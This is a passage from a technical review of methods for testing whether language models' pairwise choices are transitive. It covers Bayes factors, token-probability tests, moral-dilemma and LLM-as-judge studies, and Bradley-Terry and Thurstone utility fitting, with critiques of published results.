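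### Chance baselines and Bayes factors

A ranking among the votes is more impressive with more options. Leaving ties aside, m options have 2^(m(m−1)/2) possible patterns of majorities, and m! of them are rankings. If a fair coin decides every pair, the votes form a perfect ranking with probability

m! / 2^(m(m−1)/2).

If each pairwise choice is a coin flip, the probability that the choices form a transitive pattern is 75% for three options, about 12% for five and 0.24% for seven. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, conclude that a strong test of transitivity needs many options. They also object to studies that accept transitivity unless intransitive patterns occur more often than chance. With a dozen or more options, nearly all patterns are intransitive by chance, so such a test would count even coin-flipping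 as transitive.

Beating the baseline rules out a coin flip on every pair, but it doesn't establish weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model ranks four of seven options decisively above the other three, and those three form a cycle with 60 to 40 majorities. If each pair is sampled once, the answers still give a perfect ranking 72% of the time, because the sampled answers for those three form a cycle only 28% of the time.

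The same baseline enters the Bayes-factor method, which can give evidence in either direction. A *Bayes factor* compares how well two models predict the data on average over the probabilities each allows. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* compares a restricted model, whose choice probabilities must satisfy a transitivity condition, with an unrestricted one that allows any probabilities at all. If all the probabilities in the unrestricted model are equally likely before the data come in, the Bayes factor is

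(share of the probabilities that satisfy the condition after the data) / (share that satisfied it before).

A value above 3.16, the square root of ten, conventionally counts as "substantial" evidence for the restricted model, and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Anything in between is inconclusive. For the weak condition, the share before the data, or *prior volume*, equals the chance baseline. The share after the data can't exceed 100%, so the baseline sets a ceiling:

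| Options | Prior volume | Largest possible Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 2.67 |
| 5 | 11.7% | 8.53 |
| 7 | 0.24% | 416 |

With three or four options, the Bayes factor in favour of the weak condition cannot reach 3.16, however much data is collected. In the example where three options are ranked and the higher-ranked option wins 60 of 100 choices in each pair, the posterior probability that the condition holds is about 98%, but the Bayes factor is only 1.30. If the 60–40 majorities form a cycle instead, the posterior probability falls to about 7% and the Bayes factor to 0.09, which is substantial evidence against the condition.

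With seven options, however, a Bayes factor of 3.16 requires a posterior probability of only 0.76% for the weak condition, so a researcher could report substantial evidence for transitivity when the condition is still almost certainly false. The Bayes factor measures how much the data changed the probability, so the posterior probability is worth reporting as well. Mixtures of orderings have a lower prior probability than the weak condition, so equally good fits can produce different Bayes factors.

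### When token probabilities replace the test

Sampling tests are unnecessary when the researcher can read the choice probabilities directly. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, did this with 20 open-weight models choosing between gambles. They took the probabilities of the two answer tokens, rescaled them to sum to one, and averaged over both orders of the options. They then checked every triad against the conditions, without p-values or confidence intervals.

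This works only if the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it and the valid answers hold nearly all the probability, so models that reason first still need the sampling tests. Song and colleagues left out closed commercial models because companies can change them without notice and because undisclosed adjustments after training may alter the probabilities.

Exact probabilities can reveal cycles too small to matter. A cycle with majorities of 50.1% violates the weak condition, but a system that takes 101 votes per pair would behave almost as if the options were tied. The probabilities are also exact only for the prompts used. Song and colleagues used six ways of writing each gamble, so a claim about how a model ranks gambles under any reasonable wording would rest on a sample of six wordings.

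### Choosing a test

1. If the model answers in one token and its probabilities are available, compute the choice probabilities and check every triad directly. Report the margins along with any cycles.
2. Otherwise, choose the smallest margin that matters and use Hoeffding's formula to plan the number of samples. If the total is too large, reduce the number of options or sample each pair only until one option has the required lead.
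3. To show that a ranking exists, take equal numbers of samples for every pair and use Toyoda's test. Use Haddenhorst and colleagues' test only if there is good reason to rule out near ties.
4. To show that a cycle exists, find a suspicious triad in a first round, then draw fresh samples for its three pairs. Each majority must be significant at the 5% level in the new samples. Reusing the first round would favour triads that looked cyclic by luck.
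5. To weigh the evidence in both directions, use a Bayes factor with at least five options, and report the probability that the condition holds as well.
6. If the system only has to return one winner, pick a candidate in a first round and compare it afresh with each of the others. With fifty options and margins of at least 0.1, this takes 345 samples on each of 49 pairs, or about 17,000 answers after the first round, instead of 620,000.

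## What transitivity tests have found in language models

Published tests have found majority cycles in a small share of triads, usually under 5%. A longer list of options can still contain a cycle, and a ranking found under one procedure can reverse when the two options in each comparison swap positions. The tests also count failures in very different ways, so their headline failure rates, from under 1% to 68%, can't be compared directly.

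### Gambles

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reported poor transitivity and strong position bias in the leading models of the time. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested the stochastic conditions on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, all now old. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were the chat or instruct versions made from them.

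Each model chose between pairs of gambles drawn from five sets of five gambles. Three of the sets came from Tversky. The researchers wrote every question in six formats, giving the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, a number followed by "dollars", or a number with a dollar sign. They showed each pair in both orders and repeated each question with ten random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws, which produced 60,000 choices. For each model, gamble set and format, they calculated one Bayes factor for the weak condition and one for the mixture of orderings, 600 in all.

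Only 11 of the 600 cases gave substantial evidence against a condition, ten against the mixture condition and one against the weak condition. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

Ten seeds in each of two orders give 20 answers per pair, which is too few to reveal a mild cycle. Suppose three of the five gambles form a cycle in which each beats the next 12 times out of 20, and every other pair is unanimous and fits a ranking. The posterior probability that the true majorities form a ranking is then about 47%. The chance baseline for five options is 11.7%, so the Bayes factor is about 4, which counts as substantial evidence for the weak condition even though the votes form a cycle. With 15 wins out of 20 on each of the three pairs, the Bayes factor is 0.34, still just short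 of a violation. The single violation in 300 tests therefore shows that lopsided cycles were rare, but not how common milder ones were.

The support for the mixture of orderings is also weaker than it looks. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20 once the two presentation orders are pooled. Probabilities near one half easily satisfy the triangle condition, while only about 5% of all possible choice probabilities do, so this model would get a Bayes factor of about 19 in favour of the mixture. A model that chose at random would usually pass as well. The mixture was consistently the best-supported account of the base versions' choices, but always answering "Gamble 1" or choosing at random would produce the same result, so it isn't evidence that those models had preferences among gambles.

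The researchers also reset the seed before every question, so the same few sets of random numbers determined all the answers. The Bayes factors, however, treat the answers as independent. The published list of ten seeds also contains one number twice. Exact token probabilities, which the researchers used in their later benchmark, would have avoided both the dependence between answers and the small samples.

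### Moral dilemmas

Wasson and colleagues used exact probabilities. Between January and April 2026 they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities.

The researchers asked each model which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation was a one-sentence story about a violation of one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. One pair compared a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel with a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. At each of six levels of severity, the researchers picked one story per principle and showed all 21 pairs in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in total.

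They tested each set against the weak condition, the mixture of orderings, and a 90% version of the weak condition, in which a single ranking must predict the choice in every pair with a probability of at least 0.9. The table shows how many of the 12 sets passed each test.

| Model | Weak | 90% certainty | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
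| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Sixty percent of sets passed the weak condition, far more than the 0.24% expected for seven options if a coin flip decided each pair, but that baseline is easy to beat. The stories within a set differ in how bad people think they are, by up to about one point on a five-point scale. People rated running over the squirrel 3.2 and the bake sale 1.9. These differences make a consistent order easier to produce, and they also mean a ranking of the stories may not be a ranking of the principles behind them.

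In another respect, the 60% pass rate understates the models' consistency, because a single cycle among the 35 triads fails the whole set. The cycles that Wasson and colleagues list for the failed sets total 39 among 2,100 triads, or 1.9%. Of the 24 failed sets, 15 contain only one cycle. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek failed on the same three stories, in both orders: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says publicly that he would never buy an American product.

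The low pass rate for the mixture should be interpreted cautiously because near-certain choices can fail it by a small amount. If the probabilities are 0.99 for x over y, 0.99 for y over z and 0.90 for x over z, the triangle total is 1.08, over the limit of 1. This is why Llama 4 could meet the 90% requirement in one set and still fail the mixture in all 12. Because these probabilities contain no sampling error, even a small excess counts as a failure, so the test rejects choices that most people would call firmly ordered.

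### Swapping the two stories

Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the list of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Of the four results that did not change, two were the cycle that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek shared, and two were rankings from GPT-5.2.

The 26 changes ranged from trivial to almost total. In GPT-5.2's most severe set, only authority and sanctity, which were next to each other, swapped places. Grok, Gemini and Llama 4 each had a set in which 20 of the 21 majorities flipped. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings. The eight exceptions all came from the swapped prompts given to these three models, where it always ranked in the bottom three.

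A constant preference for the first or second position doesn't explain the reversals well. When a majority flips after the options are swapped, the model has favoured the same position both times. At the fifth severity level, this happened on nearly every pair for both Gemini and Llama 4. If fixed position preferences caused the reversals, and both models saw the same prompts, they would agree on nearly every pair or disagree on nearly every pair. In the original order, they agreed on 17 of the 21 pairs and disagreed on four.

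The near-total reversals may come from a scoring error that credited answers to the wrong story in the swapped prompts, since that would reverse a stable ranking. Another possible explanation is that position affects these models differently depending on the content. Wasson and colleagues have published the raw token probabilities, so anyone can check. Until someone does, the reversals are uncertain evidence about the models, though the smaller changes in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek don't raise this doubt.

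### How averaging creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues next averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. On these averages, four of the five models met the weak condition and passed the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as did most people in an earlier study. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages, although it had failed in all 12 separate sets.

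They call this an *aggregation artifact*, meaning that the averaging produced the structure. A small example shows how it can happen:

| Pair | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| y over z | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| x over z | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ranking | y, x, z | x, z, y | x, y, z |

Each condition gives a proper ranking, but averaging the two gives a third ranking, x over y over z, that appears in neither. The average still correctly predicts that x beats y 65% of the time when half the questions come from each condition.

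Averaging can also create agreement with a mixture of orderings, because it pulls opposing probabilities towards one half. Suppose the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 in one presentation order, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.45 when the options swap places. The first set ranks x, y, z with a triangle total of 1.30, and the second ranks z, y, x with a total of 1.25. Both totals exceed 1, so no mixture can produce either set, but a mixture can produce their averages, which are all 0.525. Gemini's swapped rankings were often close to the reverse of its original ones, so a similar effect probably explains its result.

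Wasson and colleagues state that the averaged rankings match none of the separate sets. Their detailed results show that this is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders at the fourth severity level. For DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking is one swap of adjacent items away from a ranking in a separate set, and for Gemini it is two swaps away. The averages are therefore a fair summary of the typical ranking in the original order, but they don't show how much the rankings vary, including the reversals.

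For Llama 4, averaging instead increased the number of cycles. None of its separate sets contained more than five, but its averages contained 11, out of a maximum of 14 for seven options.

### Language models as judges

Many leaderboards use one language model to judge others' responses, and a cycle in its judgments could disturb the ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* examined AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that gives models about 800 instructions and has a judge compare their responses in pairs. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old. The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens.

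They then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive. They treated any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. This means that their count includes patterns such as two ties and a win, which are not cycles. An appendix repeats the count without the tie rule, which leaves essentially only the cycles. For GPT-4-Turbo the results were:

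| Models whose responses it compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| First well ahead of second, second well ahead of third | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| First well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| First two close, third well behind | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 2.9% |

Most of the reported non-transitivity therefore comes from near ties. True cycles are much rarer than the 25% expected from coin flips, even when the three models are close in quality.

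GPT-3.5-Turbo's results show that a judge can produce few cycles without judging well. Its rate of intransitivity was between 21% and 23% with ties, and 2% or less without them. The order of the responses affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of the instructions, so averaging over both orders left many pairs almost even. The researchers suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, determined the small differences that remained. A judge that always prefers the longer response produces no cycles, even when the longer response is worse.

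The researchers conclude that position bias is a major cause of non-transitivity but not the only one, because some cases remain even when changing the order alters none of the three verdicts. For the three closely matched models, only one such case supports this conclusion. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive preferences on 68 instructions, and position had affected at least one comparison in 67 of them.

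### Why leaderboards shift without a cycle

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. Using each of 20 models as the baseline in turn produced 20 leaderboards. Only 20% of the models kept the same place on all of them, and on average two leaderboards gave 61% of the models the same place.

Yet the judge's overall win rates contained no cycle at all among the 20 models. (One appeared when the researchers used a single answer in a random order for each comparison.) The leaderboards can disagree without a cycle because a stable leaderboard requires the strong condition. Suppose x beats y:

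- If the baseline z is weaker than both, the strong condition makes p(x,z) at least as large as p(y,z).
- If z is stronger than both, it makes p(z,y) at least as large as p(z,x), so x again does at least as well as y.
- If z lies between them, x beats z and y loses to it.

Under the strong condition, every baseline gives the same order apart from ties. If the order changes with the baseline, either the strong condition fails or some win rates are too close for 800 instructions to separate. Both are plausible here, because several of the 20 models were close in quality, and Chawla and colleagues rejected the strong condition for nearly every combination of model and dataset they tested.

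The researchers' own example satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus, which is higher than both other rates. The researchers call this a subtle violation of transitivity because the Bradley-Terry model predicts 68% rather than 72% for the last pair. Their "soft" non-transitivity score therefore reflects how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits.

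One remedy for non-transitivity is to compare every model with every other and fit a single set of scores to all the results. With a correction for response length, this raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is modest, and the comparison with human votes doesn't show whether it came from removing the effects of non-transitivity or simply from using more data.

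*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max as a judge. This is the share of responses that belong to a group linked by a cycle, with ties linking responses in both directions. The earlier list of fifty options, ranked perfectly except that the last beats the first, would score 100% on this measure, although very few of its triads are cyclic. The measure is useful for its intended purpose of finding doubtful comparisons to remove from training data. When Yu and colleagues trained a judge on the filtered data, its score fell from 64% to 51%.

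### Reasoning and newer models

Wasson and colleagues' results may not apply to models that reason before they answer, and the evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models across several families and sizes satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often with reasoning switched on. But their overall score combines transitivity with three other axioms, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer cycles.

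GPT-4-Turbo, by contrast, produced more cycles as a judge when it was asked to write out its reasoning first. The number of instructions with a cycle among the three closely matched models rose from 23 to 47, although its verdicts depended less on position. Part of this rise may come from the measurement. Models are usually almost certain of their answer once they have written out an argument, so each average now rested on four nearly all-or-nothing votes instead of four graded probabilities, which makes close pairs easier to get wrong. Sampling many lines of reasoning for each pair would show how much of the rise comes from the measurement.

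Among models that answer without reasoning, newer ones nearly always choose transitively between simple options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models available in June 2026 on investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its risk. When a model preferred a to b and b to c, it also preferred a to c between 95.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI's models scored 100%, while coin flips would score 50%.

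*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a related test from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at different prices. The model averaged above 0.997 in all four areas tested, on an index where higher values mean that the choices come closer to fitting a utility function and the maximum is 1. People scored lower in similar experiments. But with only two goods, choices can't form a longer cycle unless two of them directly contradict each other, so this test could reveal little about transitivity.

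### Why the results differ

The main tests differ in almost every choice that affects the headline figure:

| Test | Models | Pooling | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | ten Llama versions | ten seeds, both orders | substantial evidence against a ranking of five gambles | 1 in 300 |
| Moral stories | five, without reasoning | none | any cycle among seven stories | 24 in 60 |
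| Judged responses | GPT-4-Turbo | two runs in each order | any non-transitive pattern among three responses, including ties | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Judged responses | Qwen2.5-Max | both orders | a response belongs to a group linked by a cycle | 68% |

Two of these results are much closer when measured as the percentage of triads that are cyclic, at 1.9% for the moral stories and between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo's judgments. The options still matter, because a simple rule that trades off one number against another can rank any list of portfolios that differ in two numbers, while a choice between cruelty to an animal and disloyalty to a team offers no such rule. Near ties and the choice of judge also matter. Pokharel and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on language models as judges, note that weaker judges tend to be less transitive.

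Whether a model counts as transitive depends on the condition tested, even on the same data. The Llama models violated the mixture condition ten times as often as the weak condition, and Wasson and colleagues' models passed the weak condition almost three times as often as the mixture condition. A report that a model "is transitive" means little unless it names the condition, the prompts and whether the researchers averaged before or after testing.

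## Fitting a utility model and seeing what it adds

A majority vote keeps only the winner of each pair, while a utility model uses how often each option won and gives every option a number. Those numbers predict choice probabilities even for unsampled pairs, which helps when there are too many options to compare every pair. But the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models return a ranking even when the choices contain cycles, so evidence that the ranking is real has to come from how closely the fitted probabilities match the answers, especially on pairs left out of the fit.

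### Maximum likelihood, step by step

Let w(x,y) be the number of samples in which the language model picked x over y, and n(x,y) the total number of samples for that pair. For any proposed set of scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a choice probability for each pair, and multiplying these over all the answers gives the probability of the whole data set. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make this probability as large as possible. In practice the software maximises its logarithm,

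ℓ = Σ w(x,y) ln p(x,y),

where the sum counts each pair in both directions. A small increase in the score of x changes ℓ at the rate

Σ [ w(x,y) − n(x,y) p(x,y) ],

summed over every other option y. At the maximum this is zero for every option, so each option's fitted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. The fit can still be wrong about individual pairs, as long as each option's errors cancel.

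A simple way to find the scores goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Write v(x) for exp(s(x)) and W(x) for the total wins of x. Start with every v equal to 1, then replace each one with

W(x) / Σ [ n(x,y) / (v(x) + v(y)) ]

and repeat until the ratios between them stop changing.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the software has to fix the origin, for example by making the scores sum to zero. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) adds constraints of this kind because redundant parameters can make the search for the best fit unstable. It also requires the comparisons to link all the options, since otherwise the data don't determine one group's scores relative to another's. An option that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves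 the fit. This happens easily with ten or twenty answers per pair, and the usual remedy is a small penalty on extreme scores.

Fitting Thurstone's model works the same way but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and the fitted and actual wins then match only approximately. If each option has its own variance, the software adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for each option. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, so the software has to fix the scale as well as the origin.

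### Rankings from data that have none

In the cyclic triad, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in 60 of 100 samples, so every option wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry likelihood has a single peak, and renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the data unchanged, so the three scores at the peak must be equal. The fit therefore predicts 50% for every pair, which amounts to indifference, although the language model's choices split 60 to 40 on each pair. Thurstone's model with equal variances gives the same result for the same reason.

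Real tallies are rarely so even. If a beats b in 61 of 100 samples, b beats c in 58 and c beats a in 60, the total wins are 101 for a, 97 for b and 102 for c, and Bradley-Terry ranks them c, a, b. It gives c a 52% chance of beating b, even though b beat c in 58 samples.

Sampling one pair more often than the others can also create an order. Suppose the researcher draws 300 samples for a and b but 100 for each of the other pairs, and each option still wins exactly 60% against the next. The pair a and b then has more weight in the Bradley-Terry fit, which predicts a over b with probability 0.56, and a over c and c over b with probability 0.53 each. The resulting ranking is a, c, b, which contradicts two of the three majorities and comes entirely from the sampling plan. If the researcher never samples a against c, the fit matches the other two pairs perfectly, ranks a, b, c, and predicts that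 a beats c 69% of the time, although the true figure is 40%.

Giving each option its own variance doesn't help, because the best fit to the symmetric cycle then matches the 60% preference in only one pair. It gives the third option a variance so large that the model predicts a nearly even split between it and each of the other two. Three such fits are equally good, one for each pair, and the software's starting point can determine which one it finds.

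These models assume a ranking from the start, so none of this is a fault in the software. Before fitting any model to human votes between chatbots, Ameli and colleagues explicitly require it to satisfy stochastic transitivity.

### Why Bradley-Terry follows the Borda score

When every pair has the same number of samples, Bradley-Terry ranks the options by Borda score. The proof uses only the condition that each option's fitted wins equal its actual wins.

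Suppose each pair is sampled n times and x has a higher fitted score than y. Against any third option z, x has a higher fitted probability of winning than y does, because p(x,z) rises with s(x) − s(z). When x and y are compared with each other, x's fitted probability of winning is above one half. Summed over all its rivals, x therefore has more fitted wins than y. Each option's actual wins equal its fitted wins, so x also has more actual wins. By the same argument, options with equal scores have equal wins. The fitted scores therefore rank the options in the same order as their win totals, and so in the same order as their Borda scores, which are the win totals divided by n times the number of rivals.

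So with equal sampling, you can get the Bradley-Terry ranking by counting wins, without fitting the model. The fit adds the spacing between options and a predicted probability for each pair. With unequal sampling, ranking by average choice probability can give a different result from Bradley-Terry. In the example with 300 samples on one pair, all three options have an average choice probability of 0.5, but their fitted Bradley-Terry utilities differ.

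### A case where the vote and the fit disagree

Suppose a language model picks a over b with probability 0.52, a over c with probability 0.55, and b over c with probability 0.95. The majorities rank a first, b second and c third. With equal numbers of samples, the two models give:

| Pair | Choice probability | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
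| a over c | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| b over c | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Order | a, b, c | b, a, c | a, b, c |

Bradley-Terry ranks b first because b wins most often. The two probabilities of choosing b sum to 1.43, compared with 1.07 for a and 0.50 for c. The fitted probabilities have the same sums, but each differs from the actual choice probability by 0.15. Thurstone's model with equal variances gives probabilities within about a percentage point of Bradley-Terry's and also ranks b first.

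The language model picks a over b, b over c and c over a more often than the Bradley-Terry fit predicts, each by 0.15. With three options and equal sampling, the errors always form a cycle like this because each option's errors must cancel. If a wins too often against b, it must win too rarely against c by the same amount, and the same reasoning applies to b and c.

The separate-variance model fits exactly with means of 12.6, 7.6 and 0 and standard deviations of 100, 3.25 and 3.25 for options a, b and c. Option a has the highest mean, but its utility varies so much that it is chosen over b or c only slightly more than half the time. The utilities of b and c vary little, so b beats c nearly every time, even though their means are closer together than those of a and c.

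An exact fit to three options is unsurprising, however, because the model has four adjustable numbers to match three probabilities (three means and three standard deviations, less two for the arbitrary origin and scale). With four options it has six numbers for six pairs. It has fewer adjustable numbers than pairs only when there are five or more options, starting with eight numbers for ten pairs. Even with three or four options, the model can't fit every set of probabilities, because it can't produce a majority cycle.

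Thurstone's general theory is even more flexible, because it lets the utilities of two options rise and fall together. Ameli and colleagues add such covariances to their models of chatbot votes. Without restrictions, a model of 500 options would need 125,250 variances and covariances, slightly more than the 124,750 pairs, so any practical version has to restrict them. Even with covariances, the option with the higher mean wins the majority on every pair, so no cycle is possible.

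More data doesn't eliminate the error that comes from fitting a model of the wrong form. Shah and colleagues simulated answers from choice probabilities that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but lie far from every score-difference model, then fitted Thurstone's equal-variance model by maximum likelihood. As they added more options, and therefore more comparisons, the model's average error stayed above a fixed level, while the error of a method that did not assume one score per option shrank towards zero.

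They also show why researchers accept such strong assumptions. If we assume only weak or moderate stochastic transitivity, estimating the full table of choice probabilities is, in the worst case, almost as hard as with no assumption at all. The existence of a ranking barely constrains how often one option beats another. A utility model can estimate probabilities for pairs that nobody sampled because its formula ties every pair to the rest, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on how well the formula describes the choices.

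### The 500 outcomes of *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues fitted the separate-variance model to the choices of 23 language models among 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The NeurIPS version of their paper describes the design most fully. For each language model, they used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, about 7%, to estimate 500 means and 500 variances. They collected ten answers per pair with the outcomes in each order, which gave 20 answers per pair and about 179,000 for each language model.

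On held-out pairs, the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's majority answer 92.0% of the time. The same procedure applied to random answers scored 50.3%. More capable models had higher held-out accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The probability of a cycle in a sampled triad fell as capability rose, and Mazeika and colleagues report that it dropped below 1% in the largest models.

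There are about 20.7 million triads among 500 outcomes. If the 1% cycle rate is the chance of a cycle when each pair in a random triad is sampled once, independently, then at most 4% of triads, or about 830,000, can have cyclic majorities, because each of those would produce a cycle at least a quarter of the time. For GPT-4o the reported probability is about 2.5%, which raises the limit to 10%.

It is doubtful that the 1% is that kind of figure. Independent fair coins produce a cycle 25% of the time, but Mazeika and colleagues report about 33% for their random baseline, so they must have calculated something else. In both versions of the paper, they explain only that they sampled triads from the graph of preferences. If they sampled only triads whose three pairs they had all asked about, they had few to choose from, because a random 7% of pairs would complete only about 7,700 of the 20.7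 million triads. The 4% ceiling therefore depends on how they calculated the 1%, though a low cycle rate is still evidence against widespread, lopsided cycles in the triads they sampled.

The procedure for choosing pairs starts with about 500 random pairs, two for each outcome, and fits the model. It then finds unsampled pairs whose fitted means are among the closest 10% and whose outcomes have had the fewest comparisons so far. It queries up to 500 of these, refits, and repeats about 17 times. If too few pairs qualify, it relaxes the limits and then adds random pairs.

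Asking about close pairs is a sensible way to learn a ranking if one exists, and Mazeika and colleagues report that it gives higher accuracy than random pairs for the same number of questions. However, it can fail to show that no ranking exists. Tversky's participants tended to prefer each gamble to the next one down the list, but preferred the last to the first. An adaptive procedure that had placed the first and last gambles far apart would be unlikely to compare them again, so it could miss this cycle.

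After the last round, the researcher may add pseudolabels to the data and refit. A pseudolabel is a confident prediction from the fitted utility model about a pair that nobody asked about, treated as if it were an answer. If a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.8 each, Bradley-Terry predicts that a beats c 94% of the time. Adding that prediction makes the order look better supported, though no new answer supports it, and the language model might actually prefer c to a. Anyone using this step should also report results without it.

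**What 92% accuracy shows.** The NeurIPS version states that the evaluation pairs are always held out and chosen at random, so a pseudolabel or a skewed choice of training pairs can't inflate the score directly. But random pairs from a long list are mostly easy to predict, because the two items are usually far apart. In a ranking of 500, two random items are 167 places apart on average, and only 4% of pairs are within ten places of each other.

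A language model could get similar results with only a coarse order. For example, it could sort the 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100 and always pick from the higher tier. Within each tier, a single coin flip fixes the choice for each pair, so the outcomes there have no order. A utility model would correctly predict every choice between tiers and about half of the choices within a tier, for an accuracy of about 90%. Just under 1% of all triads would be cyclic.

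Mazeika and colleagues argue that goodness of fit distinguishes random choices from choices with an underlying utility function, because random choices are very unlikely to be nearly transitive over a large set. This is true if every choice is a coin flip, and the gap between 92.0% and 50.3% rules that out. The gap doesn't rule out the five tiers, so it is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices follow a broad order, but not that the order extends to neighbouring outcomes in the list.

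Accuracy can also understate how good a fit is. If the true choice probability is 0.6, the majority of 20 answers picks the more probable option about 76% of the time, ties 12% of the time and picks the other option 13% of the time. Even a utility model with perfect probabilities would therefore miss some majority labels. Some of the 8% that the fit to GPT-4o's choices misses may be sampling noise rather than inconsistency.

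**A second fit on top of the first.** The exchange rates between human lives, the paper's best-known result, depend on another layer of fitting. For each country X, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of outcomes involving different numbers N of people, then fitted the curve

U = a ln N + b

to those utilities. The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two countries' curves give the same utility. On this basis they report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

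If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(g/a), where g is the gap between them. A large ratio can come from a strong preference between countries or a weak response to numbers. For example, with a slope of 0.1 and a gap of 0.23, the rate is ten to one. But if every utility has a standard deviation of 1, the language model would choose the favoured country only 56% of the time when the numbers are equal. These values are invented, and the real preference may be much stronger. The ratio alone can't distinguish these two cases, so a report of an exchange rate should also give the choice probabilities at equal numbers.

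### Checking a fit

**Residuals by triad.** A *residual* is the observed share of wins minus the fitted probability. For any triad, we can add the residuals around the loop, for a over b, b over c, and c over a. In the three-option example, they add up to 0.45. If the fit is right, such sums should differ from zero only by sampling error.

Bradley-Terry allows a similar check before fitting. Under that model the log-odds around a triad must sum to zero, and in the example they sum to 0.08 + 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.82. A large sum shows that Bradley-Terry is wrong for that triad but does not establish a cycle, since the majorities here rank the options a, b, c. In a longer list, if one option's results against nearly every rival are closer to 50% than the fit predicts, that option probably needs a larger variance.

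**Held-out pairs.** The researcher should hold out whole pairs rather than some of the answers to each pair. If half the answers about a and b stay in the fit, predicting the other half mostly tests whether the language model repeats itself. In the cycle where nobody asked about a and c, the fitted utilities matched the other pairs perfectly but predicted the wrong choice between a and c.

It also helps to report accuracy separately for pairs that are close together in the fitted ranking and pairs that are far apart. The five-tier example would then score near 100% on distant pairs and near 50% on close ones. The researcher can find out how much of the shortfall is noise by drawing a second set of samples for the held-out pairs and checking how often the two sample majorities agree.

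**Calibration.** A utility model can predict every majority correctly and still get the probabilities badly wrong. In an earlier example, a language model chose x over y and y over z with probability 0.95 each, but x over z with probability only 0.52. Bradley-Terry fits these as 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80. It predicts all three majorities correctly, but each probability is off by 28 percentage points, and it rates x over z, the closest pair, as the most lopsided.

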